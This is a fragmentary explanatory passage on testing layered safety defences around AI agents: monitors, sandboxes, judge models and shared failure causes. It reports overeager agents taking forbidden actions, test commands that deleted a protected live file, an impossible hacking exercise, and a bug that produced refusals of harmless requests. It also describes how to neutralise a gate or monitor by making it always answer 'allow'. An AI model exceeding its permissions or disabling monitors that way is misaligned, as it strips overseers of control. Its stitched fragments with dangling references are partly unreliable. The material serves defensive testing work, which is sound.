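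A broken layer can also go unnoticed because the model refuses to follow the wrong instruction. The retailer should therefore also send the harmful command directly to each fixed layer, bypassing the model. The best way to disable a gate or a monitor is to leave it in place and make it always answer "allow", because deleting it may change how the system handles the requests that used to go to it.

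The test should cover all five kinds of error, and each wrong instruction should be paired with a correct version that differs only in the faulty passage. Qu and colleagues built their tests of overeager agents this way. They also required logging to be in place before a run began for every channel through which a forbidden action could happen, because an unlogged violation would count as good behaviour.

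Tests that involve the model need many repetitions, because a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent is still plausible after 20 runs without harm (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Tests of a fixed rule need fewer repetitions but more varied cases, as the gap in Jing's sandbox shows.

To find out whether layers share a cause of failure, the operator has to give the same false information to everything that might rely on it. Disabling layers one at a time won't reveal this. The retailer could tell the agent, the monitor and the approver that the network is closed, while leaving open one connection to a dummy server it owns. If all three accept the connection, they count as one layer for that error.

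Since its intrusions, Anthropic has added a related test, a wrongly configured hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope. It had never before combined an impossible task with mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. The results are hard to interpret because a model that believes the test environment is a simulation is correct. Tests of fixed layers don't have this problem, since a firewall applies the same rules whatever the model believes.

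These tests can cause real damage. When Jing first ran commands without the sandbox, two of them reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check on planted files revealed the deletion. Jing restored the file and excluded such commands from the next run. The practice system should have no route to the live one and no credentials that work there.

The test should also include harmless tasks. A bug in Jing's system made it refuse two kinds of request every time, which looked like extra caution in the overall figures. Jing also found that one deliberately added fault had silently stopped taking effect, so the tester should confirm that each fault is taking effect.

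A layer can change even when the operator does nothing. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as a judge, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was the model name in each call's record. An operator who doesn't save that name may be relying on test results for a different monitor from the one now running.
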